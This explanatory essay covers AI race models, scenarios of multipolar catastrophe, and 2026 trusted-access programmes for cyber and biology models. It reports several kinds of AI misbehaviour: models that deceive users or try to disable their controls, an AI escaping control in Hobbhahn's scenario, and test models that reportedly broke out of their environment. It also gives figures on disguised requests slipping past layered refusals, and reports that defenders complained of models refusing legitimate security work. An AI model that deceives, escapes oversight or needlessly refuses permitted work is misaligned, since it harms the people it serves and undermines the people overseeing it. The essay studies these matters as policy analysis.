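The leader can't raise its safety level above Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, without losing the race. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, with safety capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. At enmity 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader can stop at 0.4 because the follower would gain nothing by overtaking. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4, and the follower values that success half as much as its own, so its payoff is also 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with safety just under 0.4, for a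 payoff of just under 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. The two would then undercut each other until the leader reached 0.4.

This leaves both teams worse off. If they had taken every precaution and let the leader win, the leader's expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower's 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower can't be trusted to hold back, because overtaking a fully careful leader would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8.

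### More teams and more knowledge

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as random, with every value from 0 to a set maximum equally likely. The higher the maximum, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. If the maximum is close to zero, no team takes any precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

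| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, mainly because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. But more teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the best of five is rarely weak. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

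Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that, in their model, ignorance of the teams' capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. A team that doesn't know where it stands expects only a modest gain from each cut in safety, while one that can see a rival just behind it knows that a little more caution would lose it the race. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only its own strength.

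Their practical suggestions were to merge teams, share discoveries, build trust between competitors and favour lines of research in which recklessness gains little.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

Of the model's strong assumptions, the most questionable is probably the payoff it assigns to disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, every competitor receives 0 if disaster strikes, so the harm falls on all of them equally. This also makes a team with an enmity of 1 indifferent between the world's ruin and a rival's success, and few companies are that hostile to each other.

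If a disaster gives each team a payoff of −C instead of 0, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + C)/e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 1, a disaster as bad as victory is good (C = 1) lowers the risk from 80 to 60 per cent, and one four times as bad removes it. But if the teams are exactly level (Δ = 0), they still abandon every precaution, however bad the disaster, because the smallest cut in safety is enough to win.

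That last result depends on the assumption that teams can reduce safety by tiny amounts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can only pause, which is completely safe, or race towards superintelligence with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model also allows catastrophe to be worse for a state than defeat. If the states consider catastrophe bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it a minor loss, or if they are nearly level and the winner takes everything, both race.

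Two other outcomes lie in between, neither of which appears in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In one, both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. The obstacle is then a lack of trust, which diplomacy could remove. In the other, the leader is confident enough to pause, but the weaker state races because it sees its only chance to win. The claim that self-interest always compels states to race therefore depends on an assumption about how bad states think a catastrophe would be. However, the 15 per cent figure is a loose reading of surveys of AI researchers, and a real pause would not be perfectly safe.

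### When rivals can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but real companies can speed up or slow down every month after seeing what their competitors do, which changes the result a good deal. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that set their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. In their model, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if at least one firm gets ahead of the safety research.

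If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival won't, so endless racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between these levels, either racing or holding back can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The gain from racing is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would earn more if they held back together.

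So a greater danger can make firms act more safely. When the risk is low, firms in the model accept it indefinitely because they care less about distant profits, even though a low risk that continues forever eventually ends in disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on information also differs from the 2013 finding. They find that restraint becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, since the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because a team that chooses only once uses the information to work out how much safety it must give up, while a firm that can respond to its rival uses it to check that the rival is still holding back.

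Greater openness between rival developers can sometimes make a race more dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can't start again once they stop. They find that both firms stop by a definite point if each immediately sees what the other does, but may race until disaster is certain if news travels very slowly. Making slow news somewhat faster can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the firms trust each other too little, they race to the end in every equilibrium.

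### How much of the danger comes from racing

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the harm done by rivalry. His model follows three companies from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Each company goes too fast because it wants the prize for arriving first and because it bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. In most of Gan's calculations, the prize matters more.

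Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, so we can't use his model to estimate how dangerous the real race is. The common rule is also more drastic than it sounds. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so halving the share a company devotes to making AI more capable delays it by only about four months. By his formula, stretching the period to 69 months would mean cutting that share from a half to less than a thousandth. The benefit also depends on safety researchers using the time well, because if they learned nothing, a slower race would only mean living longer with dangerous systems.

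One company's restraint achieves much less in Gan's model, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful, finding that if a company can convincingly commit itself to caution, its competitors should slow down too. But they agree that the number of firms matters, because dividing the same resources among more firms leads the firms to spend more on speed and less on safety. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even when each expects building the AI to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." With fewer firms, giving each more money or computing power can make the race safer,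 because they spend some of it on safety. Armstrong and colleagues could not have found this, because the teams in their model have no budget to divide.

There is little evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

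Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker, and in one version of the analysis it could easily have been chance. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so someone needs to repeat the experiment before we rely on them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer could harm everyone.

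### Disaster without a decision

All these models have a winner, or at least a leader, whose choices bring on the disaster. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thinks that if AI goes wrong, it would most typically do so in a messier way, which he describes in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025).

At least three developers are within six months of one another when AI becomes able to do the work of top researchers. Staff move between companies and take ideas with them, so no lead lasts. The models sometimes deceive their users or try to disable their own controls. Developers catch the serious attempts, and the benefits clearly outweigh the harm, so each new release looks reasonable. Then, within six months to three years, AI goes from matching human experts to far surpassing them, and neither the companies nor their governments have a plan.

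Several dangers now become acute at about the same time. States may go to war because one of them is about to gain a decisive advantage. A malicious group may cause a pandemic. A company or a country may seize power, or an AI may escape everyone's control. Hobbhahn doesn't know which would happen first, and he finds this unsatisfying because it leaves no single problem to solve. Everyone involved can blame someone else for forcing them to act.

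One of Hobbhahn's readers objected that a single accident that killed dozens of people would turn the public against AI before things got that far. Hobbhahn replied that by then even a severe loss of life would look small beside the benefits. The history of nuclear power partly supports both views, since the French continued to support it after accidents elsewhere, while the Germans and Italians did not. Part of Hobbhahn's timetable has already proved correct. As he expected, AI has done some high-quality original research in 2026, which another reader had flatly ruled out.

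*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a disaster that happens gradually, without a crisis. In this scenario, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. Those that automate more of their decisions work faster and win business, so the rest have to follow. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They supply people with plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can persuade a court that they are doing harm. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended and too necessary to stop. They gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

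Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that keep up instead of falling behind. Both versions end the same way as the original, because competitive pressure drives the outcome and any company can fill any role. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one person away. Similarly, shutting down or reforming one AI company might achieve nothing, because another would take its place.

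Some readers suspected that the real cause was one Critch had left out, that the machines in his story had acquired the wrong goals, since an AI that truly served its company's shareholders would not let them run out of air. Critch answered that an AI can serve its owners well without serving them perfectly. For example, a board that finds regular meetings with its automated chief executive too slow will tell it to stop checking in, while wishing that every other board would keep such meetings. This explains well how people might lose control step by step, but less well why they would never take some of it back, given that keeping humans alive would cost such rich companies very little. Critch concedes that the cost is small in the long run, but he fears that companies willing to ignore human needs would win early on.

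Hobbhahn and Critch expect different warning signs. Hobbhahn predicts a short, frightening period in which almost everyone knows that something terrible could happen, followed by an identifiable event such as a war or a coup. A calm person in the right position might prevent that event, so he favours work that could help within a year, and one of his readers suggested emergency response teams. Critch predicts that things could go wrong while people are prosperous and mostly pleased. The warning signs would be undramatic, such as a growing share of business decisions that no person reviews. Emergency teams would have no distinct event to respond to, and only a change in the terms of competition would help.

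Critch also describes a sudden disaster in which two countries automate their response to a nuclear attack and a false alarm kills everyone. He adds that leaving the final decision to people might not help if they have orders to retaliate and receive false information from the system.

### What competition does for safety

Competition has also made many products safer. Companies want AI that does what they ask, and a company whose accounting software invents figures will soon lose customers to a rival. A participant in *ai arms race*, a forum discussion of the 2013 model, pointed out that a team may need some degree of safety for its AI to work in the real world. If so, the first precautions make a team faster, and no team would cut safety to zero. Critch acknowledges that competition has improved safety in some industries, and he would welcome a market in which firms compete to supply better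 regulation.

This works best for faults that customers notice. They find out within days that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but they can't tell from using it that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe next year. Most of the victims of that catastrophe would also not be its customers.

Rival developers may notice failures that customers miss, because they have the skill to find them and a strong reason to publicize them. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this possibility in a model of an AI race, where a developer who skips precautions may be found out and lose its income for that round. Suppose there are two developers, and skipping precautions makes a developer 50 per cent faster. Against a careful rival, a careless developer's share of the market rises from 50 to 60 per cent. By the paper's formulas, a one-in-six chance of exposure in each round is enough to cancel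 that gain, and against a careless rival a one-in-eleven chance is enough to remove the advantage of skipping precautions. These figures leave out the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which would raise the chance needed. Even so, exposure might not have to be very likely to make a difference, provided it comes before the disaster. A dangerous model that a company uses only internally would be much harder for a rival to expose.

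The best argument for competition may be that it stops any one developer from ruling everybody else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a widespread belief that whoever first automates AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one and then easily disarm all opponents. A monopolist would have nobody to race against and so, in the 2013 model, no reason to skimp on safety, but nobody could restrain it either.

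Having several strong competitors could even reduce enmity, because losing is less frightening when no winner can dominate. But strong competitors also tend to stay close to one another, and a narrow lead makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team formula, if the lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, enmity has to fall by half to keep the risk the same. And if small leads do grow into enormous ones, competition would protect us only until someone pulled ahead.

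In Gan's model, one way to keep developers level without making them reckless is for every company to publish its discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private. Full publication would also give the discoveries to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

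## The view that dangerous capabilities should be kept to vetted users

Some people favour nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. In AI this usually takes the form of trusted access, where developers let anyone use a model for ordinary work but give only vetted users its dangerous capabilities.

Most people would lose little if dangerous capabilities were kept to vetted users. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as hacking and biology. On a test of scientific research reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the public version scored 74.6 per cent and the version for vetted organizations scored 75.3 per cent. An accountant would not notice the difference, but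 a security researcher would, so developers vet such people instead of refusing everyone.

Restricting access also gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that runs a hospital's network. If the software's maker has the model three months before criminals do, it can write a fix and the hospital can install it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals may attack before the fix arrives. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for withholding a model in April, and the programmer Simon Willison agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

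Finally, a developer can later relax rules that prove too strict, but it can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has a reason to start with a small group of users. This reason isn't decisive, because strictness can also do permanent damage. For example, criminals could break into a hospital's computer systems while its security team waits for approval to use the model.

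In the calculation about many actors, the danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of people capable of an attack. Limiting access to 10,000 vetted users instead of a billion anonymous ones could therefore greatly reduce the danger, as long as the vetting works and nobody else can get the same capability elsewhere.

### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give one of the fullest statements of this view in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think that governments can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage, but that terrorists are too unpredictable to deter. They therefore argue that states should limit what terrorists can do.

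Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to control advanced AI chips as they control nuclear material. Governments license the sale of enriched uranium and plutonium, measure each shipment before and after its journey, and tell their allies about suspicious orders. Chips and nuclear material are both very hard to make, and inspectors can count both. More chips also make a more capable model, much as more fissile material can make a bigger explosion. Hendrycks and his co-authors report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

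Supporters of this view expect even bitter rivals to cooperate on keeping dangerous capabilities restricted. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-interest, and after the Soviet collapse it helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons. By the same logic, the United States should want China to keep track of Chinese AI chips, since neither country gains if terrorists get them.

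The comparison with uranium works for building a model but much less well for using one. Every new bomb needs more uranium. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but anyone with the weights can then copy them at almost no cost and run them on far fewer chips. The correlation also shows only that whoever has the most chips will tend to have the best model, not that a given dangerous ability will keep requiring a lot of computing power. The physics of a bomb doesn't change from year to year, but if engineers learn to train the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on chips has to become ten times stricter to have the same effect.

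Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing to protect the weights separately, as governments protect the instructions for making biological weapons. They also don't expect nonproliferation to last forever, and they want policymakers to use the time it provides to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Where access can be limited

Chips are the earliest point at which governments can intervene. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that sellers need a licence naming the recipient of each high-end chip, and that officials visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known places. That is usually enough to tell what country it is in, so it could shut itself down if it had been smuggled abroad. Other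 features would stop a chip from running without regularly renewed permission, or let it connect only to approved chips. These measures could keep a terrorist group or a small hostile state from training a leading model of its own, but they would do little against a person who misuses someone else's model over the internet.

A developer can also limit what a model learns by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. This could still help after someone steals or publishes the weights, because there is no safeguard to remove, although a determined person could try to teach the model what it lacks. Filtering the data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so removing texts about hacking would leave the main source of that ability in place.

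Protecting the weights partly requires ordinary security, such as limiting access to staff who need it and checking new employees' backgrounds. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to keep out well-funded terrorists and to stop employees who believe all AI should be free. They don't think companies can keep out the most capable governments without crippling themselves. They say Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that expelling them would send that talent abroad.

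People who hold this view worry more about a developer publishing a model's weights than about a rival superpower stealing them, since anyone can get published weights, including the people most likely to make a biological weapon. They therefore want an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The developer of a closed model can also train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type and what the model writes, and interrupt the model when its internal activity indicates a forbidden subject. None of these safeguards is reliable alone, so developers combine them. If four safeguards each missed one dangerous request in five, and their failures were unrelated, only one dangerous request in 625 would get past all four. In practice, a request disguised to get past one safeguard will often get past another, so more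 get through than this calculation suggests.

Vetting users makes these safeguards more effective because it limits how often people can try to get past them. With the odds above, an anonymous person who could open new accounts at will would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding within 625 attempts. If the developer knew who the person was and banned them after ten, the chance would be under 2 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to biology, where scientists already have to justify their access to hazardous materials. A virologist with a good reason could get help that the model would deny to a new, anonymous account.

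The last place to intervene is the physical world. A person who wants to make a virus from written instructions needs DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Those companies can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the instructions came from a closed model, an open one or a library, so it would still help if every other limit had failed. But it works best against pathogens already on a list, and only if all suppliers take part. Machines that let laboratories make their own DNA would bypass the suppliers' checks unless the manufacturers built in their own. Hacking has no equivalent physical step to screen, since an attacker needs only a computer and a connection. Access to the model therefore matters more in computer security, where developers have limited it most.

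### The programmes of 2026

A user who asks a model to find the weaknesses in "my code" may want to fix them, or may be lying about whose code it is. OpenAI described this problem in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). To address it, the company began a trusted access pilot in February, in which it judges the user as well as the request by verifying identities and watching for suspicious activity.

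In April, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in a system known for tight security. Other users could access only Anthropic's weaker models, but the company gave Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use.

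A week later OpenAI widened its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI also gave the model to American and British government institutes for testing. Anthropic had picked organizations whose software mattered most, while OpenAI wanted criteria that any legitimate defender could meet.

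The two companies' policies have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from individuals too, under rules set out in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has two tiers, which it introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws |
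| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, normally up to 75 users each | Authorized attacks that test a system's defences |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, normally up to 25 users each | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Finding and fixing flaws with general models that have looser safeguards |
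| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organizations | Advanced research with models trained for security work |

Applicants for Anthropic's lowest tier of access must prove their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. For the middle tier, a company's own testing team must provide much more, including evidence of its skill and confirmation that someone responsible for each system has approved the test. The company must also carry out background checks. The American government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier. Even approved users may not extort money, interfere in elections or destroy data on a large scale.

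Both companies monitor what vetted users do. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt. OpenAI required individual members to use physical security keys from September, so that a criminal could not get in with a stolen password. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect such measures to stop all misuse.

Biology has similar programmes. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, for vetted users, and Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists. Delay is less automatically useful here, because nobody can patch the human body as they would software. It helps only if people use the time to prepare vaccines, treatments and protective equipment.

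OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September showed how a company might offer a very dangerous model to the public. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level of hacking ability for which the company requires its strongest safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release, then let a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work and planned to give Daybreak Blue members the same access next. Fortune (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers refuses such work.

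When OpenAI tested disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. About one in 12 still got past the model's refusals, so OpenAI adds other safeguards. One of them, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is a stricter setting for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, so ordinary users face a small inconvenience.

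In November, OpenAI offered an even stronger specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at staying within the limits that researchers set. That mattered because some of the summer's most alarming break-ins involved no malicious user, so vetting customers would not have prevented them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into part of an online platform for AI code.

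### Do the limits hold back the wrong people?

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders complained in the summer that the leading models refused their legitimate requests. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks or getting around a login, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent, the version for Daybreak Blue members completed 2 per cent, and the specialist model for Daybreak Red completed 95 per cent. In another test, described in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks and Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all.

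These tests are mostly attacks, so they don't measure how useful the lower tier is for reviewing code or investigating a break-in. But defenders sometimes have to attack their own systems to find out whether a flaw is serious. According to The Vanguard USA, some defenders told the news site TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against criminals who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

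OpenAI can reply that defenders who need more can apply for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's answer is to give people the results of a powerful model without letting them give it instructions. As Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), a company can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but it can't ask the model to write an attack. This is more useful to a hospital that wants its software repaired than to a researcher who needs to follow an unexpected lead.

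Whether the complaint is right depends mostly on how capable open models are. While open models are far behind, a limit on the best closed models hinders attackers more than defenders. Once open models catch up, which has recently taken months rather than years, the limit hinders only the people who obey it. Developers should therefore loosen each limit as open models approach the same ability. Both companies have done some of this, but neither has tied its rules to what open models can do.

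### Who gets left out

Project Glasswing began with large technology companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that much of the world's software depends on free, open-source components, whose maintainers often have little money. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Anthropic's previous best model. The paper also notes that the programme seemed to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls power stations and factories.

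Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. But Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, roughly a thousand times as many as it had let in. Since then it has opened applications to individuals and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Mythos 5.2 costs 68 per cent less per word than Mythos Preview did. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidized access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others.

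Money and access don't solve the whole problem, because finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. OpenAI's project to help open-source maintainers had identified 1,885 possible problems and produced 661 repairs, of which maintainers had accepted 458. An accepted repair protects nobody until people install it. In a survey cited by the institute, only 15 per cent of organizations that run industrial equipment installed repairs at least once a month, partly because they can't easily shut down something like a power station to update it. A three-month head start is therefore much less useful to a water utility that updates its pumps once a year than to a browser company that updates its users overnight.

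### Who decides whom to trust

Private companies now decide which defenders can use the best tools. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Anthropic, for example, sells a security product that runs on Mythos and also decides which other security firms may build on the model. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic reviews those applications too.

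OpenAI accepts part of the criticism. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wants to replace personal judgement with clear criteria and automatic identity checks. This would make decisions more consistent, but OpenAI would still write the criteria.

Banks are a precedent for private companies checking their customers on the public's behalf. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security practitioner Graham Helton compares Anthropic's programme to the American laws that require banks to verify who holds each account and make them liable for what criminals do with the money. Hendrycks and his co-authors also favour liability, and would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause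 serious harm. This would discourage careless approvals, but a company that is liable for the bad customers it accepts, and not for the good ones it rejects, will probably reject too many. Small organizations without certificates or a public record would be the easiest to turn away.

Governments could instead decide who gets access, and in June the American government briefly did. On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, which frustrated the security teams that had begun to rely on them (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Two weeks later the government let the company restore some access to Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026), and at the end of the month it lifted the remaining restrictions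 (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In the meantime, the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous tool. But this order excluded people by nationality rather than conduct, and a hospital in France had no say in it. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over its large-scale security work, but in October the company was still choosing its own users.

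## The view that society should prepare for capabilities to spread

Vetting an AI system's users protects people only while nobody can get the same capabilities elsewhere. Some writers expect that to be true only for a short time, because they think dangerous capabilities will spread whatever companies and governments do. They would use that time to make society harder to hurt.

### Why spread is easier to delay than to prevent

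The cost of creating a given AI ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, an ability that cost $100 million to create would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. A government can watch the few companies that spend $100 million on a model, but it can't watch everyone who has $10,000.

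Controls also have to hold everywhere. If most countries require safeguards and one doesn't, developers can release unprotected models from there. A single leak can defeat controls too. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week someone had posted it publicly.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI may make devastating attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them and that nobody can yet stop them reliably. But she thinks supporters of nonproliferation confuse two targets. The first is the best model in the world, which she calls a "frontier target". It takes more chips and money to train each year, so governments can find the few companies able to make it. The second is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, which she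 calls a "fixed-capability target". It becomes cheaper every year after it first appears. Preventing terrorism means controlling this second kind of target.

Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Real bombs never became easier to make in this way, but Toner says an AI task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

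### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, society knows roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. For computer attacks, Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest models' skills into defensive software, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. Her suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, monitoring for outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

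Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays its end, and better forecasts can lengthen it by making it start earlier. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help. If she was right, well over a year of that buffer has passed.

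Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so the newest model can protect everyone against the older ones that have spread. Toner thinks this will sometimes work, but a better model can't protect a water company unless someone turns it into a tool the company can use.

She acknowledges that her approach could fail if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. It could also fail if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Her approach doesn't cover the danger that people lose control of AI itself. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to that, because they have long experience of bad people using new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. She doesn't reject chip controls in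 general. They can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they might limit how many companies or countries can train the best models.

Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors less than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but they too see their controls as a way to gain time. The two sides differ mainly over where money and political effort should go.

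### Avoid, defend, remedy

To work out what preparation would involve, Bernardi and colleagues break an AI disaster into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety work tries to change the first two steps. Adaptation takes those steps as given and tries to avoid the dangerous use, defend against the initial harm or remedy the damage that follows. They compare adaptation to building flood defences, which climate policy includes alongside cutting emissions.

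If someone wants to use an AI model to start an epidemic, society can prevent that use by making the attempt harder, for example by having DNA suppliers check orders and customers. The threat of prison may also discourage some people.

If the attempt succeeds anyway, defence means keeping the first infections from becoming a large outbreak. Early detection matters a great deal because epidemics can grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, health officials who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner, perhaps by testing sewage, face one thirty-second as many cases.

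Cleaner air slows the spread of a disease even before anyone has noticed it, and can help later measures stop the outbreak. If each infected person would normally infect three others, ventilation and air filters that prevent half of those infections would cut the figure to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. If masks and staying at home then prevented 40 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Without the cleaner air, the same masks and isolation would cut the figure only to 1.8, and the outbreak would still grow.

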